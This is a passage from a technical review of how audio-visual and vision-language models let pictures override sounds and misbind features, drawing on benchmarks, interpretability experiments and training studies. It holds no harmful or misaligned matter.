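| | Own sound (cello) | Other sound (trumpet) |
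|---|---|---|
| Own image (cello) | 3 | 1 |
| Other image (trumpet) | −1 | −3 |

The audio effect is the average change in the margin when the sound changes and the image stays the same. The image effect is the average change when the image changes and the sound stays the same:

audio effect = ½ × [(3 − 1) + (−1 − (−3))] = 2

image effect = ½ × [(3 − (−1)) + (1 − (−3))] = 4

The Shortcut Index is the image's share of the total, ignoring any minus signs:

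Shortcut Index = 4 ÷ (2 + 4) = 0.67

For a question about sound, the index should be 0, because changing the image shouldn't change the answer. Here the image has twice as much effect as the sound. The model's answer is "yes" for a trumpet sound with a picture of a cello, and "no" for a cello sound with a picture of a trumpet. Yet it answers correctly for both original clips, so it would get full marks on a test of ordinary videos.

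Using all four combinations matters because the effect of one input can depend on the other. If a clear picture of a cello already makes "yes" almost certain, adding the cello sound can't raise the margin much. Averaging over both images measures the sound's effect more fairly than a single swap.

Ma and Lin applied the test to questions about musical performances and questions about everyday sounds. HumanOmniV2 is a further-trained version of Qwen2.5-Omni, and MiniCPM-o-2.6 belongs to a separate model family.

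| Model | Music, questions about sound (ideal 0) | Music, questions about the picture (ideal 1) | Everyday sounds (ideal 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Omni | 0.48 | 0.75 | 0.29 |
| HumanOmniV2 | 0.50 | 0.72 | 0.30 |
| MiniCPM-o-2.6 | 0.55 | 0.80 | Not reported |

In both families, the image affected answers about musical sounds about as much as the sound itself did. The question also had some effect, since the image's share of the influence rose when the question was about the image.

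The figure of one half doesn't apply to all sounds. For Qwen2.5-Omni, the audio effect was 1.64 and the image effect 1.68 on the music questions, compared with 2.91 and 0.95 on the everyday ones. This may be because telling a cello from a viola by ear is harder than telling a dog from a car, so the image has more influence on the answer.

An index near one half could also arise if the margins were noise, since random changes would affect both inputs equally. Ma and Lin checked this by shuffling the pairings of clips and questions 1,000 times. The average effects fell to around zero, far below those with the original pairings. The different result for questions about the picture is also evidence against noise. However, the index uses absolute values, so chance variation will keep it somewhat above 0 even for a model that doesn't use the image.

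The still image is a more serious limitation. It can show a cello but not whether the bow is moving, so the results may not apply exactly to video.

### Are swapped clips a fair test?

One objection to these tests is that real videos almost never show a cello that sounds like a trumpet. A model trained on millions of ordinary videos reasonably predicts the sound of a cello when a cello is on screen, so a test that penalizes this might seem to measure only how the model handles unrealistic videos.

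The expectation is useful when a sound is faint or ambiguous, but most questions in these tests are about what is audible, and those have a correct answer however odd the combination. If the soundtrack is silent, the video contains no thud, even when it shows a skateboard crashing. Mismatches are also more common than the objection implies. People put music over holiday footage, add narration, mute clips before posting them and film parked cars while a siren passes out of view.

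AVHBench and the visual dominance part of CMM both include real, unedited videos in which a visible object makes no sound, and models make the same kind of error on them. Ma and Lin also present every image and every sound in its original combination, so an unusual image or a poor recording can't by itself explain the difference between matched and conflicting inputs.

The objection is right that these tests don't show how common the error is. Wen and colleagues chose accidents because they suggest obvious sounds, and half the inputs in Ma and Lin's grids conflict by design. A model that fails on 87% of muted accident videos might rarely invent a sound in ordinary use, because the sound the picture suggests is usually there. Conflict items can show that a model relies on the picture, but estimating how often that leads to a false answer would require someone to listen to every video in a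 representative sample of real ones.

### What yes/no questions miss

A yes/no question names the sound it asks about, so the model doesn't have to identify the sound on its own, but the name may prompt it to agree. Yes/no questions also can't show what a model would leave out of a description. In Selvakumar and colleagues' street scene, a model could correctly answer "yes" when asked about the siren and still omit it when describing the scene.

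Asking models to describe sounds in their own words can reveal both the sounds they invent and the sounds they miss. Baid and colleagues took 400 clips from AVHBench, made another 400 with swapped soundtracks, and asked models to describe only what they heard. One clip showed frogs while a woman spoke and a cat meowed on the soundtrack, and the existing models they tested described croaking. Another showed cows standing on a hillside while a man spoke and birds sang, and the models described someone leading cows up a hill.

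Descriptions are harder to score. Baid and colleagues used a model to write the reference descriptions from the original captions and the sound, then checked a random tenth by hand and found 95% of those accurate. That is good enough to compare models that differ widely, but some of the apparent errors in such a test will be mistakes in the reference. A description that omits a sound is also ambiguous, because the model may not have detected the sound or may have left it out as unimportant.

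### When sound misleads vision

The opposite error is to report seeing something that is only audible. Leng and colleagues give the example of a village under dark clouds, with thunder on the soundtrack but no lightning in the picture. A model that reports seeing lightning has used the sound to answer a question about the picture.

Most models are less likely to report seeing something they can only hear. In AVHBench, Gemini-Flash made this error in about 14% of cases, but reported hearing something it could only see in 69%. The rates for Video-LLaMA2 were 29% and 38%. In CMM, Gemini 1.5 Pro correctly denied seeing 82.0% of the absent things that the sound suggested, but correctly denied hearing only 34.0% of the absent sounds that the picture suggested.

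Researchers disagree about whether sound makes models much worse at answering questions about the picture. Baid and colleagues found that adding sound raised accuracy on AVHBench's questions about visible objects from 61.5% to 77.2%, while adding more video frames lowered accuracy on its questions about sound from 76.8% to 74.0%. They conclude that models are fairly robust to interference from sound. But Kim and colleagues found that removing sound raised Video-LLaMA2's score on the questions about visible objects from 75.2% to 80.7% and cut its false sightings from 29% to 11%. The two teams may have removed the sound in different ways, and a model that normally receives a soundtrack could do badly simply because one is missing. *AVI-Bench* (2026) supports Kim and colleagues' result more broadly, since most of the models it covers improved when they received only the modality the question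 needed.

At least one model, OmniVinci, reverses the usual pattern on AVHBench but not on CMM. In Deng and colleagues' tests, it scored 74.5% on AVHBench when the picture could mislead it about the sound, and 71.2% when the sound could mislead it about the picture. *PACD* reports the same ordering, at 72.2% and 68.8%. On CMM, both papers found OmniVinci slightly better at resisting misleading sound than misleading pictures.

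## Why does the picture override the sound inside these models?

Research suggests that audio-visual language models often recognise a sound but fail to use it, and answer from the picture instead. The evidence comes from measuring and altering the calculations inside open models, whose weights anyone can download. Researchers are less certain where in the network this failure happens and what in training causes it.

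### Adding sound to a language model

To build such a model, developers usually start with a language model trained on text and connect existing image and sound encoders to it through adapters. They then train the parts together in stages.

The *Qwen2.5-Omni Technical Report* (2025) describes the model used in many of the experiments below. Its language model came from the text-only Qwen2.5, its vision encoder from the image and video model Qwen2.5-VL, and its audio encoder from Whisper, a speech recogniser. The developers first kept the language model fixed and trained the encoders on images and sounds paired with text. They then added to the training 800 billion tokens (the small units a model divides its input into) of images and video, 300 billion of audio, and 100 billion of video with sound.

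Some developers add sound only after the model can handle images. *OmniVinci* (2025) describes audio training that starts from a version of the model already trained on vision. In *HyperCLOVA X 8B Omni* (2026), the developers add the audio encoder last, and at that stage they train only its adapter, and only on speech recognition. This training rewards the adapter for passing on words, but not for passing on other sounds, such as a siren.

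Some training recipes use more audio than images. The *Qwen3.5-Omni Technical Report* (2026) lists 1.99 trillion tokens of audio, compared with 0.95 trillion of images, 0.14 trillion of video and 0.29 trillion of video with sound.

### Sounds that register but go unreported

Selvakumar and colleagues ran their main experiments on the smallest version of Qwen2.5-Omni, which has about 3 billion weights. They used 500 clips from AudioCaps, a collection of YouTube videos with human-written descriptions of their sounds. Half the clips kept their own soundtracks. For the other half, the researchers paired videos and sounds with very different descriptions, so that the picture couldn't suggest the sound. For example, they paired a video of a bird on a wire with the sound of a man talking over running water.

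The researchers asked the model to describe the picture and sound in each clip. Another language model, Qwen3-32B, compared each answer with reference descriptions and gave separate scores for sound and picture. The average score for sound was 60% on the original clips and 23% on the swapped ones.

To find out whether the missing sounds had registered, they used a technique known as the logit lens. A language model passes each token through a stack of layers, and each layer updates a list of numbers that represents the token. After the last layer, the model multiplies the list by a fixed matrix to get a score for every word in its vocabulary. The logit lens applies that matrix to the list from an earlier layer:

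word scores at layer *l* = W × (the token's list of numbers at layer *l*)

The highest-scoring word roughly indicates what the token represents at that point. Selvakumar and colleagues found words such as "drill", "engine", "horse" and "keyboard", sometimes in Chinese, at the positions holding the soundtrack. Most appeared in the last five layers. The words named sound sources more often than actions, and descriptions such as "light music" were rare. The judge model then scored how well the decoded words covered the sounds in the reference descriptions.

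| Model | Sound score of written descriptions, swapped clips | Score of decoded words |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Omni 3B | 23% | 61.4% |
| MiniCPM-o 2.6 | 22.1% | 75.4% |
| VideoLLaMA 2.1 | 34.1% | 59.9% |

These columns aren't directly comparable. The judge marked written descriptions down for inventing sounds, but the score for decoded words measures only how many of the real sounds were there. A long list of decoded words also has more chances to include the right one than a short description does. Scoring both the same way would probably narrow the gap, but it wouldn't close it, because in some cases the decoded words included the correct sound and the written description left it out.

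An, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Omni-Modal LLMs Know More Than They Say*, reached a similar conclusion by another method. They tested models separately on extracting the content of each input and on answering questions that depended on that content. As they added more kinds of input, accuracy on the questions fell sharply while extraction accuracy held steady. Models also answered better after first writing out what an input contained, which suggests that the information was there but hard to use in its original form.

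They link this to language models' bias towards text. When generating an answer, the models paid much more attention to written words than to pictures or sound, even when the words were irrelevant to the question. This may explain why both pictures and sounds are harder for the models to use than text, but not why the picture overrides the sound.

### Blocking the picture

In each layer, a token collects information from earlier tokens through attention, a set of weights that add up to 1. Selvakumar and colleagues measured these weights while Qwen2.5-Omni wrote its descriptions. The sound received 40 to 50% of the attention in the first six layers and almost none after that. The picture's share grew through the middle of the network and reached 20 to 40% in layers 15 to 30.

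A large attention weight doesn't prove that the model used the information, so the researchers also tried attention knockout. They set the attention scores between chosen tokens to minus infinity, which makes the weights zero, and measured how the output changed. They blocked attention from the generated words to either the picture or the sound, nine layers at a time. They asked about one modality at a time, with "describe what you see" or "describe what you hear". The table gives the approximate relative change in the score. On swapped clips, the largest changes came from blocking attention in the final layers.

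| Description requested | Blocked input | Original clips | Swapped clips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | Sound | Falls 10% | Falls up to 50% |
| Sound | Picture | Falls 10% | Recovers about 50% |
| Picture | Sound | No clear change | No clear change |
| Picture | Picture | Falls 10% | Falls 40% |

On the original clips, blocking the sound made descriptions of the sound only slightly worse, because the model could infer most of it from the picture. On the swapped clips, blocking the picture in late layers improved descriptions of the sound almost to the level for the original clips. Blocking the sound, however, didn't improve descriptions of the picture.

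This is the best evidence that the picture causes the errors, because the researchers changed only the model's access to the picture and kept the clip and the question the same. They also found a large improvement in VideoLLaMA 2.1 and a smaller one in MiniCPM-o 2.6. Blocking the picture helped MiniCPM-o with sound even on the original clips.

The test is weaker evidence that the picture actively suppresses the sound. Attention weights must add up to 1, so blocking the picture also shifts its share to the remaining tokens, including the soundtrack and the question. The improvement could come from removing misleading information, from giving more weight to everything else, or from both.

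Another limitation is that the judge belongs to the same Qwen family as the main model it scored. Two graduate students also scored 200 of the answers, and their scores correlated fairly well with the judge's, at 0.82 for sound and 0.73 for pictures (1 would be a perfect correlation). But the students, like the judge, read the written descriptions without watching the clips, so this check couldn't catch errors in the reference descriptions.

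The picture's effect also depends on the task. Selvakumar and colleagues report that on AVHBench's yes/no questions about the sounds of visible objects, accuracy was 75.6% with the picture and 73.0% without it. The picture seems to do more harm when a model has to describe the sound in its own words, or when the mismatch between picture and sound is more extreme.

Finally, these experiments used small open models and mostly sounds other than speech. Wen and colleagues found similar errors in much larger models and in Gemini 3.1 Pro, but the internal cause could be different there. Outside researchers can't run a logit lens or attention knockout on a closed model to check.

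### Where the two signals meet

Selvakumar and colleagues concluded that picture and sound are combined mainly in the deepest layers. Suharitdamrong, Awais and colleagues (2026) challenged this in *From Senses to Decisions*, using the same 3-billion-weight model. When they gave it multiple-choice questions about people speaking in videos, they also saw attention to the picture jump near the end, at layer 31. But most of that attention went to a few attention sinks, tokens that attract a lot of attention whatever they contain.

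Blocking information from the picture and sound from reaching any of the text, starting at layer 31, left accuracy at 42.5%, compared with 42.2% normally and 25% for guessing. Deleting the picture and sound tokens after layer 26, and most of the question after layer 29, changed results by no more than one percentage point on any of six tasks. Other knockout tests in the same study suggest that picture and sound interact in the early and middle layers, pass into the tokens of the question, and reach the answer from there.

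This finding casts doubt on the attention measurements, since a high weight on the picture may mean very little. The knockout result still holds, because blocking the picture in late layers did change the descriptions. The results may differ because the tasks do. The model can collect what it needs for a single-letter multiple-choice answer before it reaches the last layers, but it may go back to the picture for each new detail in a longer description. Suharitdamrong and colleagues accept that the model may use different routes for the two tasks. They also ran their knockout tests only on questions the model had answered correctly, and haven't yet tried them on deliberately mismatched clips.

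If the logit lens can decode a sound as a word only in the last five layers, that may be too late to affect a short answer. However, earlier layers could hold the same information in a form that the logit lens can't decode.

The choice of tokens to block can also change the result. *Text Dominance in Paralinguistic Conflict* (2026) tested audio models on recordings accompanied by a false written claim about the speaker. The claim still misled the model when only the final answer position was blocked from attending to it. Blocking every position after the claim raised the share of answers that agreed with the recording from 0% to 53% for the speaker's emotion, and from 7% to 72% for the speaker's identity. The tokens in between had probably passed the claim's information to the answer position. A knockout may therefore have no effect because the information reached the answer another way.

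Yan, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Text-Dominance*, also found signs of an earlier decision. They gave ten models 1,000 items in which a sentence, an image and a sound each pointed to a different answer, and asked which option best described the example. Eight models chose the image more than half the time, including Gemini 3.1 Pro at 72%. The other two leaned towards the text. No model chose the sound much more than a fifth of the time. When the researchers left out the text and paired an image with a sound, every model favoured the image. None of these choices was wrong, because the question didn't say which input to use.

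The researchers then trained a probe, a simple classifier, on each layer of the open models to predict which modality the final answer would follow. The probes did little better than chance in the first 30% of layers and improved sharply between 40 and 70% of the way through. The best probe from each of three models could also help identify false reports on AVHBench's questions about sound. Given a random false report and a random correct answer, the probe gave the false report the higher risk score 76 to 89% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The preference is therefore detectable in the middle layers, although a probe can't show that the model uses this information.

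The evidence for a purely late override is weaker. Sudheer, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Compositional Failure in Audio-Visual LLMs*, applied the logit lens to VideoLLaMA2-7B and found that its leading answer stopped changing at about layer 25, near the end. They propose that the model detects the mismatch in layers 15 to 18 and then overrides it. But to find the parts involved, they disabled attention heads (small units within each layer) one at a time on 100 clips, and counted a head as relevant if the failure rate changed by one percentage point, which is a single answer. They acknowledge that the link between the two stages is only a correlation.

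### Does the preference come from training on images first?

Selvakumar and colleagues looked for the source of the bias by comparing Qwen2.5-Omni with Qwen2.5-VL, which can't process sound. They asked Qwen2.5-Omni to describe the sounds in a video. For each token (a word or part of a word) in its answer, they gave Qwen2.5-VL the same video and the preceding tokens, and recorded how highly it ranked the token Qwen2.5-Omni had chosen. Among the tokens that described sounds, 66.06% were Qwen2.5-VL's first choice and another 19.30% were its second or third, even though it had no sound input.

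One clip showed a helicopter over a city, but its soundtrack contained a crying baby and a child speaking. Qwen2.5-Omni described a "clear and distinct" helicopter sound, in words that matched Qwen2.5-VL's first choices. Qwen2.5-Omni also mentioned a child speaking, but Qwen2.5-VL ranked those words much lower, as expected if they came from the soundtrack.

The 85% figure overstates how much the answers depend on the picture, for two reasons. Half the clips had their original soundtracks, so the correct sound often matched what the picture suggested. Qwen2.5-VL also received the part of the answer already written, which makes many tokens easy to guess. For example, any competent language model could complete "the sound of a heli" without the video.

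Qwen2.5-VL is also not quite the parent model that this comparison requires. According to the *Qwen2.5-VL Technical Report* (2025), it started from the text-only Qwen2.5. Qwen2.5-Omni's language model did too, so some of the agreement between the two models probably comes from that shared starting point. InternOmni provides a cleaner test because its developers built it directly on the vision-language model InternVL. In that comparison, 70.62% of the sound-related tokens were InternVL's top-ranked prediction, and only 10.07% fell outside its top three.

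These comparisons show that adding sound changes the answers less than it should, but not that training on images first is the cause, which Selvakumar and colleagues present only as a possibility. OmniVinci's developers also trained it on vision before sound, yet on AVHBench, misleading pictures fooled it slightly less often than misleading sounds did. A more direct test would be to train the same model twice, once with images first and once with sound first.

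### When one input learns faster

Older research explains how one input can crowd out another during training. Wang and colleagues showed in 2020 that a network trained on several inputs together can do worse than one trained on a single input. The reason, as *Does Gradient Conflict Predict the Understanding–Generation Trade-off?* (2026) summarises it, is that the input the network learns from faster dominates the gradient, which is used to update the network's weights.

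A simplified example shows how this happens. Suppose a network adds a score *v* from the picture to a score *a* from the sound, and converts the total into a probability for the correct answer:

p = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(v + a))

With the usual training loss, the signal to increase either score has size 1 − p. At the start, v and a are both 0, so p is 0.5 and both parts of the network receive a signal of 0.5. If the picture part learns quickly and v reaches 3 while a is still 0, p rises to about 0.95 and the signal falls to about 0.05. The sound part now learns at a tenth of its original rate, because the network's answers are already nearly right and there is little error left to correct.

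In *Modality Competition* (2022), Huang and colleagues gave this effect its name and proved that it occurs in simplified networks. For each category in their analysis, the network's random starting weights happen to suit one input slightly better than the other. The network quickly learns to recognise the category from that input and barely learns to use the other.

The theory doesn't predict that the picture will always override the sound. In an experiment from *Shaping Initial State Prevents Modality Competition in Multi-modal Fusion* (2025), sound dominated, and the information that only the picture could supply fell almost to zero. *Boosting Multi-modal Model Performance with Adaptive Gradient Modulation* (2023) found no consistent link between the type of input and its strength in the competition. In one of its datasets, the network underused the picture even though it was more informative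 than the sound. The same problem arises with other sensors. *SiMO* (2026) found that a driving system trained on lidar and camera together did worse than one trained on lidar alone, and attributes this to lidar learning faster and holding back the camera.

These experiments trained models on all the inputs together, whereas developers train many audio-visual language models in stages. If a model learns to use pictures first, that head start could have a similar effect to faster learning. Once it can describe a barking dog from the picture, training it on a video of a barking dog with the real soundtrack leaves little error for the sound to correct. This is a plausible explanation for why the picture overrides the sound, but the studies of competition didn't test it on models of this kind.

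Developers still design models to avoid this problem. *When Does Sharing Work?* (2026) describes a single encoder for images, video, audio and audio-visual clips. Its developers add up the gradients from all four before each update to the weights, so that no one type of input can temporarily dominate training.

### Rewards that don't check for listening

Developers usually refine a model after its initial training. In supervised fine-tuning, they train it on example answers. In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own answers and a reward makes the better ones more likely. Neither process necessarily teaches the model to use the sound. Ye and colleagues note that the usual rewards for these models depend only on whether the answer is correct and properly formatted. When picture and sound agree, a model can therefore get the full reward by using only the picture.

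Ma and Lin checked whether such training helps by measuring their Shortcut Index, the image's share of the effect on an answer. On questions about musical sounds, the index stayed near 0.5 in HumanOmniV2, which other developers made from Qwen2.5-Omni by fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. The 95% confidence interval for the change from the original model was −0.019 to +0.061.

They also ran 1,000 steps of reinforcement learning themselves on a fine-tuned version of Qwen2.5-Omni, rewarding only correct, well-formatted answers. The image's effect on answers about sound grew about twice as much as the sound's effect, though the index rose by only 0.003.

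Ma and Lin then tried to reward the use of the right input. In four versions of the reward, the model described the picture and sound before answering, and a judge model also assessed that description. Three of these rewards increased the image's effect on answers to questions about sound, and the fourth gave an inconclusive result. One of the three increased the image's effect without increasing the sound's. Its judge gave credit for descriptions of the picture about three times as often as for descriptions of the sound, so it mostly rewarded the model for describing the picture.

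The index rose by only 0.019 with that reward, and its changes with the other two were too small to distinguish from zero. The experiments are better evidence that these rewards failed to remove the shortcut than that they made it much worse.

Another check by Ma and Lin suggests why rewarding the final answer has so little effect. They considered a reward for answers that changed when they swapped the sound but not when they swapped the image. They tested it on four responses to each of 179 prompts, keeping the model's written reasoning fixed while they changed the inputs, and no response earned the reward. Once the model had written its reasoning, its answer depended far more on that text than on the image or the sound.

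## Why do models give the right feature to the wrong object?

A model can use everything in its input and still combine it wrongly. For example, a vision-language model, which takes in images and text and answers in text, might be shown a red square and a blue circle but report a blue square and a red circle. It has detected both colours and both shapes but paired them wrongly. People make the same mistake, called a binding error, when they can't attend to each object in turn. Models also make binding errors across different types of input, for example by attributing a sentence to the wrong person in a video.

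### Why a list of features isn't enough

The simplest way to encode a scene is to give each feature one unit, which switches on if that feature appears anywhere. A red square and a blue circle switch on "red", "blue", "square" and "circle", and so do a blue square and a red circle. Because the two scenes produce the same code, no later stage of the network can tell them apart. Greff and colleagues call this ambiguity the "superposition catastrophe" and illustrate it with a red apple and a green pear.

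Adding units for position makes the ambiguity worse. "Left" and "right" would both be on, and the list would fit four scenes instead of two, since the square could be either colour and on either side. For three objects that all differ in colour, shape and position, the list would fit 36.

A separate unit for every combination removes the ambiguity, but the number of units grows too fast. Ten colours, ten shapes and ten positions need 30 feature units or 1,000 combination units. A fourth property with ten values raises those numbers to 40 and 10,000. Combination units also generalise badly, because nothing a network learns about red triangles carries over to red squares.

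Most image networks keep a separate list of numbers for each small patch of the image, so "red" and "square" stay together if they come from the same patch. But an object usually covers several patches, and the model still has to find the right ones to answer a question about it.

### Errors rise when objects share features

*Understanding the Limits of Vision Language Models* (Campbell, Rane and colleagues, 2024) tested four leading models of the time: GPT-4v, GPT-4o, Gemini Ultra 1.5 and Claude Sonnet 3.5. Newer models have replaced all four, but the pattern of errors shaped later research.

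The researchers asked the models to list every object in images of 10 to 15 coloured shapes. For each image they counted the feature triplets, sets of three objects in which one pair shares a feature and another pair shares a different feature. A green X, a green triangle and a yellow triangle form a triplet, and a model that mixes up their features might report a yellow X. Errors rose with both the number of objects and the number of triplets. The red square and the blue circle share neither colour nor shape, so that scene has no triplets and should be easy.

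A search task showed the same thing. When models had to find a green L among red Ls and green Ts, their accuracy was about 90% with five objects and fell substantially as the researchers added more. The number of objects alone can't explain the drop, because the models always found a green circle among red circles, even with 50 objects in the image.

The evidence from the listing task is less direct. Campbell and colleagues scored each list by the number of changes needed to correct it, so missing objects and misread colours counted as errors along with swapped features. The result shows that models make more errors when objects share features, but not that every additional error was a binding error.

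### How a model looks up an object

Assouel, Campbell and Webb (2025), in *Visual symbolic mechanisms*, looked for the cause inside one open model, Qwen2-VL-7B. They gave it a grid of coloured shapes and a caption that described all but one of them, and asked it to describe the remaining object. Just before the model answered, its middle layers mostly represented that object's position, and its later layers represented the object's colour and shape. The model seems to work out a position first and then use it as an index to retrieve the features there.

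To test this, the researchers swapped the position information attached to two objects and asked the model for the colour of one. Swaps in the later layers were 93 to 99% effective at making the model give the other object's colour.

When objects shared features, the position signal was weaker and accuracy was lower. The researchers then tried to repair the signal by replacing the model's internal state at one layer with the average state from easier images in which the missing object was in the same place.

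| Grid | Fewer shared features | More shared features | More shared features, after repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 × 3 | 99% | 89% | 94% |
| 4 × 4 | 79% | 59% | 70% |

The repair recovered about half of the lost accuracy, so a weak position signal causes a good part of the errors. The repair isn't practical, because the researchers had to know where the missing object was. The other half of the loss may have a different cause, or the average state may be an imperfect substitute.

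Campbell and colleagues had argued that binding errors imply that a model reuses the same colour and shape features for different objects, because a model with a separate unit for every combination wouldn't make such errors. Haputhanthri, Campbell and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Binding Visual Features Point by Point* by comparing Qwen2.5-VL-7B's representations of single objects. Objects that shared a colour or a shape had partly similar representations. The overall pattern correlated at 0.93 with the one expected from reusable features, and at 0.63 with the one expected from separate combinations.

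When the model searched for a particular object among many, most of its attention went to objects that shared the target's colour or shape. Haputhanthri and colleagues conclude that overlapping representations interfere with each other and cause the binding errors. Attention weights alone are weak evidence of a cause, but this explanation fits both the effect of triplets and the weaker position signal.

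### Is the information there at all?

A model could also make binding errors because its image encoder never recorded which features belong together. Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Formalizing the Binding Problem*, provide a way to measure this. They call the list of objects present in a scene O and the model's internal representation Z, and define:

binding information = I(O; Z) = H(O) − H(O | Z)

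H(O) is the uncertainty, in bits, about which objects are present, and H(O | Z) is the uncertainty that remains once the representation Z is known. Suppose an image is equally likely to show a red square and a blue circle or a blue square and a red circle, so H(O) is 1 bit. A list of features is the same for both scenes, so it contains 0 bits of binding information, while a representation that separates the scenes contains the full bit.

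Huang and colleagues applied this to images of 18 objects in up to six colours and six shapes, where the uncertainty was 39.9 bits. They trained probes to work out which objects were present from the output of DINOv2, an image encoder that produces one summary of the whole image and a representation of each patch. The best probe using the summary left 20.6 bits of uncertainty, so it recovered 48.5% of the binding information. A probe using all the patches left 3.1 bits and recovered 92.2%. Both percentages are minimums, because a better probe might recover more.

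Vision-language models usually receive the patches, so they may have nearly all the information they need but make errors when retrieving it. This resembles the audio-visual models that register a sound but leave it out of their answers. However, the patch result comes from one encoder and simple synthetic images, and Huang and colleagues note that a model may not use everything a probe can decode.

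### Looking at one object at a time

If the patches contain the right information, a model should make fewer errors when it has fewer objects to confuse. The simplest way to reduce the number of objects is to split the image. In another test, Campbell and colleagues showed models three pairs of shapes, either in one image or in three separate ones. When the pairs were separate, accuracy at identifying all the features rose from 85% to 100% for GPT-4v and from 97% to 100% for GPT-4o. Claude Sonnet 3.5 already scored 100% with a single image. Splitting only works if someone knows where to cut, and it can make relations between objects in different pieces harder to judge.

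Another method is to have the model point, by writing down each object's coordinates before it answers. Haputhanthri and colleagues studied this in Molmo-7B, which its developers had trained to point. As the model wrote each pair of coordinates, its attention moved to the matching object, although nobody had trained the attention directly. When the researchers replaced the attention pattern for one object with the pattern for a later one, the model skipped the objects in between and continued from the later one. This is good evidence that the attention controls the search.

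They also fine-tuned one version of Qwen2.5-VL-7B to answer directly and another to point first. Both were almost perfect in a search task with one target among 50 objects. When the researchers added more copies of the target, which should make it easier to find, only the version that pointed stayed accurate. The other had apparently learned some regularity of the training images instead of how to search.

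A counting test gave a more dramatic result that is harder to interpret. After training on images with up to ten objects, the direct version's accuracy fell to 0% on larger counts, while the pointing version still did well. But the direct version may have learned never to output a number above ten, which has little to do with binding.

On photographs, both versions performed poorly even on counts that had appeared in training, although pointing still generalised better to larger counts. The method also needs training examples that give every object's coordinates. Haputhanthri and colleagues generated these automatically for simple scenes, but doubt that this is feasible for a wide range of tasks.

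### What hard negatives teach

Developers also try to reduce binding errors by training on hard negatives, which are wrong answers that differ from the right one in a single detail, such as "left of" instead of "right of". They hope the model will have to check the picture to tell the answers apart. Chodavarapu (2026) tested this in *What Does Hard-Negative Fine-Tuning Teach Multimodal Large Language Models?* with questions about spatial relations, colours, counts, and parts and wholes, each with one right answer and two hard negatives.

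He fine-tuned three open models and tested them on similar questions, with the picture and with a plain grey image in its place. He also tested them on spatial questions from CV-Bench, an independent benchmark. The table shows accuracy before and after training. Guessing would give 33% on his own questions and 50% on the CV-Bench ones.

| Model | Own questions, with picture | Own questions, grey image | CV-Bench spatial questions |
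|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | 48.5% → 51.1% | 39.2% → 44.6% | 57.6% → 60.8% |
| LLaVA-NeXT | 53.0% → 59.8% | 39.0% → 42.6% | 62.8% → 85.9% |
| Idefics2 | 52.2% → 52.6% | 45.9% → 48.8% | 63.8% → 69.8% |

On the first set of questions, LLaVA-1.5 and Idefics2 improved more without the picture than with it. They had mostly learned which answers tend to be right. Only LLaVA-NeXT clearly made better use of the picture.

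The CV-Bench gains are more encouraging, especially for LLaVA-NeXT, and came mainly from the spatial questions in the training set. When Chodavarapu trained LLaVA-NeXT only on questions whose answer was "left" or "right", it also improved on questions about "above" and "below". That improvement was about two thirds as large as the one from training on all the spatial questions, so the model learned something about layout as well as the meaning of particular words. But on true/false statements about spatial relations, no model gained more than about three percentage points.

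The training did not improve LLaVA-1.5's accuracy on colour questions, which was 73.3% before and 72.4% after. These questions are the closest to the example of the red square and the blue circle, because they ask for the colour of a named object.

The hard negatives may not have caused the gains. LLaVA-1.5 scored 51.3% on Chodavarapu's questions after training on the correct answers alone, and 51.5% with the full method. Training also made the model more likely to say an object was present. On a difficult test where half the right answers were "yes", its share of "yes" answers rose from 43% to 62%.

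### Voices given to the wrong face

In videos with several speakers, an audio-visual language model can recognize every word correctly and still attribute a sentence to the wrong person. *Uncovering Ordinal-Matching Bias in Audio-Visual LLMs* (Jung, Jang and colleagues, 2026) tested this with videos of four to six animated animals, which each named one country, in random order. The researchers asked which country a particular animal had named, or which animal had named a particular country.

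The open models did little better than guessing. They tended to match the first voice to the first face, the second voice to the second and so on, counting faces from left to right and top to bottom. The table gives the results for four animals, where guessing would give 25% in both columns. The ranges cover the two types of question.

| Model | Correct answers | Answers that match voices to faces in order |
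|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Omni | 26–27% | 70–75% |
| video-SALMONN2+ | 28–34% | 53–67% |
| Qwen3-Omni | 26–28% | 59–68% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 97–98% | 25% |

To confirm that position was responsible, Jung and colleagues swapped the position codes of the top two animals inside the models and left the picture unchanged. When they asked video-SALMONN2+ what each animal had said, its agreement with the order on screen fell from 67.4% to 39.5%, while its agreement with the swapped order was 68.9%. The Gemini result shows that current models can solve this task, at least when the speech is clean and speakers don't overlap.

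Real conversations contain more clues. *SocialOmni*, a benchmark by Xie, Huang and colleagues (2026), has 2,000 questions about who is speaking in real videos. Each has four options, which combine the right or wrong speaker with the right or wrong words. A model that recognised all the words but guessed the speaker would score 50%. Qwen3-Omni scored 74.7%, but Qwen2.5-Omni scored only 41.0% and OmniVinci 29.8%. The Gemini models in this test received no sound, so their scores don't measure how well they match voices to faces.

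Qwen3-Omni did far better here than with the animals, perhaps because a voice can match a person's age or sex, or because the camera often cuts to whoever is talking. Its score dropped only slightly, from 75.3% when the speaker was clearly visible to 70.9% when the speaker was hidden, off screen or otherwise hard to identify. A good score on real videos is therefore weak evidence that a model matches voices to lip movements.

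A small amount of training largely fixed the problem with the animals. Jung and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Omni on 400 synthetic videos of people whose speaking order was unrelated to their position, and its accuracy with four animals rose to 97–98%. In a control, they used the same material but always had the people speak in order of position. Accuracy stayed at about 25%, and the model matched voices to faces in order 98% of the time. The improvement therefore came from training examples in which the shortcut fails.

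The improvement carried over only partly to real videos. Qwen2.5-Omni's score on the *SocialOmni* speaker questions rose from 38.9% to 54.8% in these tests, compared with 39.5% for the control. On AV-SpeakerBench, it rose only from 44.8% to 48.4%. Suharitdamrong and colleagues explain that each question in that benchmark gives a cue in one modality and asks about the other at the same moment. For video-SALMONN2+, the average gain on real videos was 2.6 percentage points, most of which the control also achieved.

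*HumanOmni-Speaker* (2026) instead adds an encoder for high-frame-rate video. That may help with fast or messy conversations, but Qwen2.5-Omni's results with the animals show that a model doesn't always need a new encoder to match a voice to a face.

### How far the vision findings carry over

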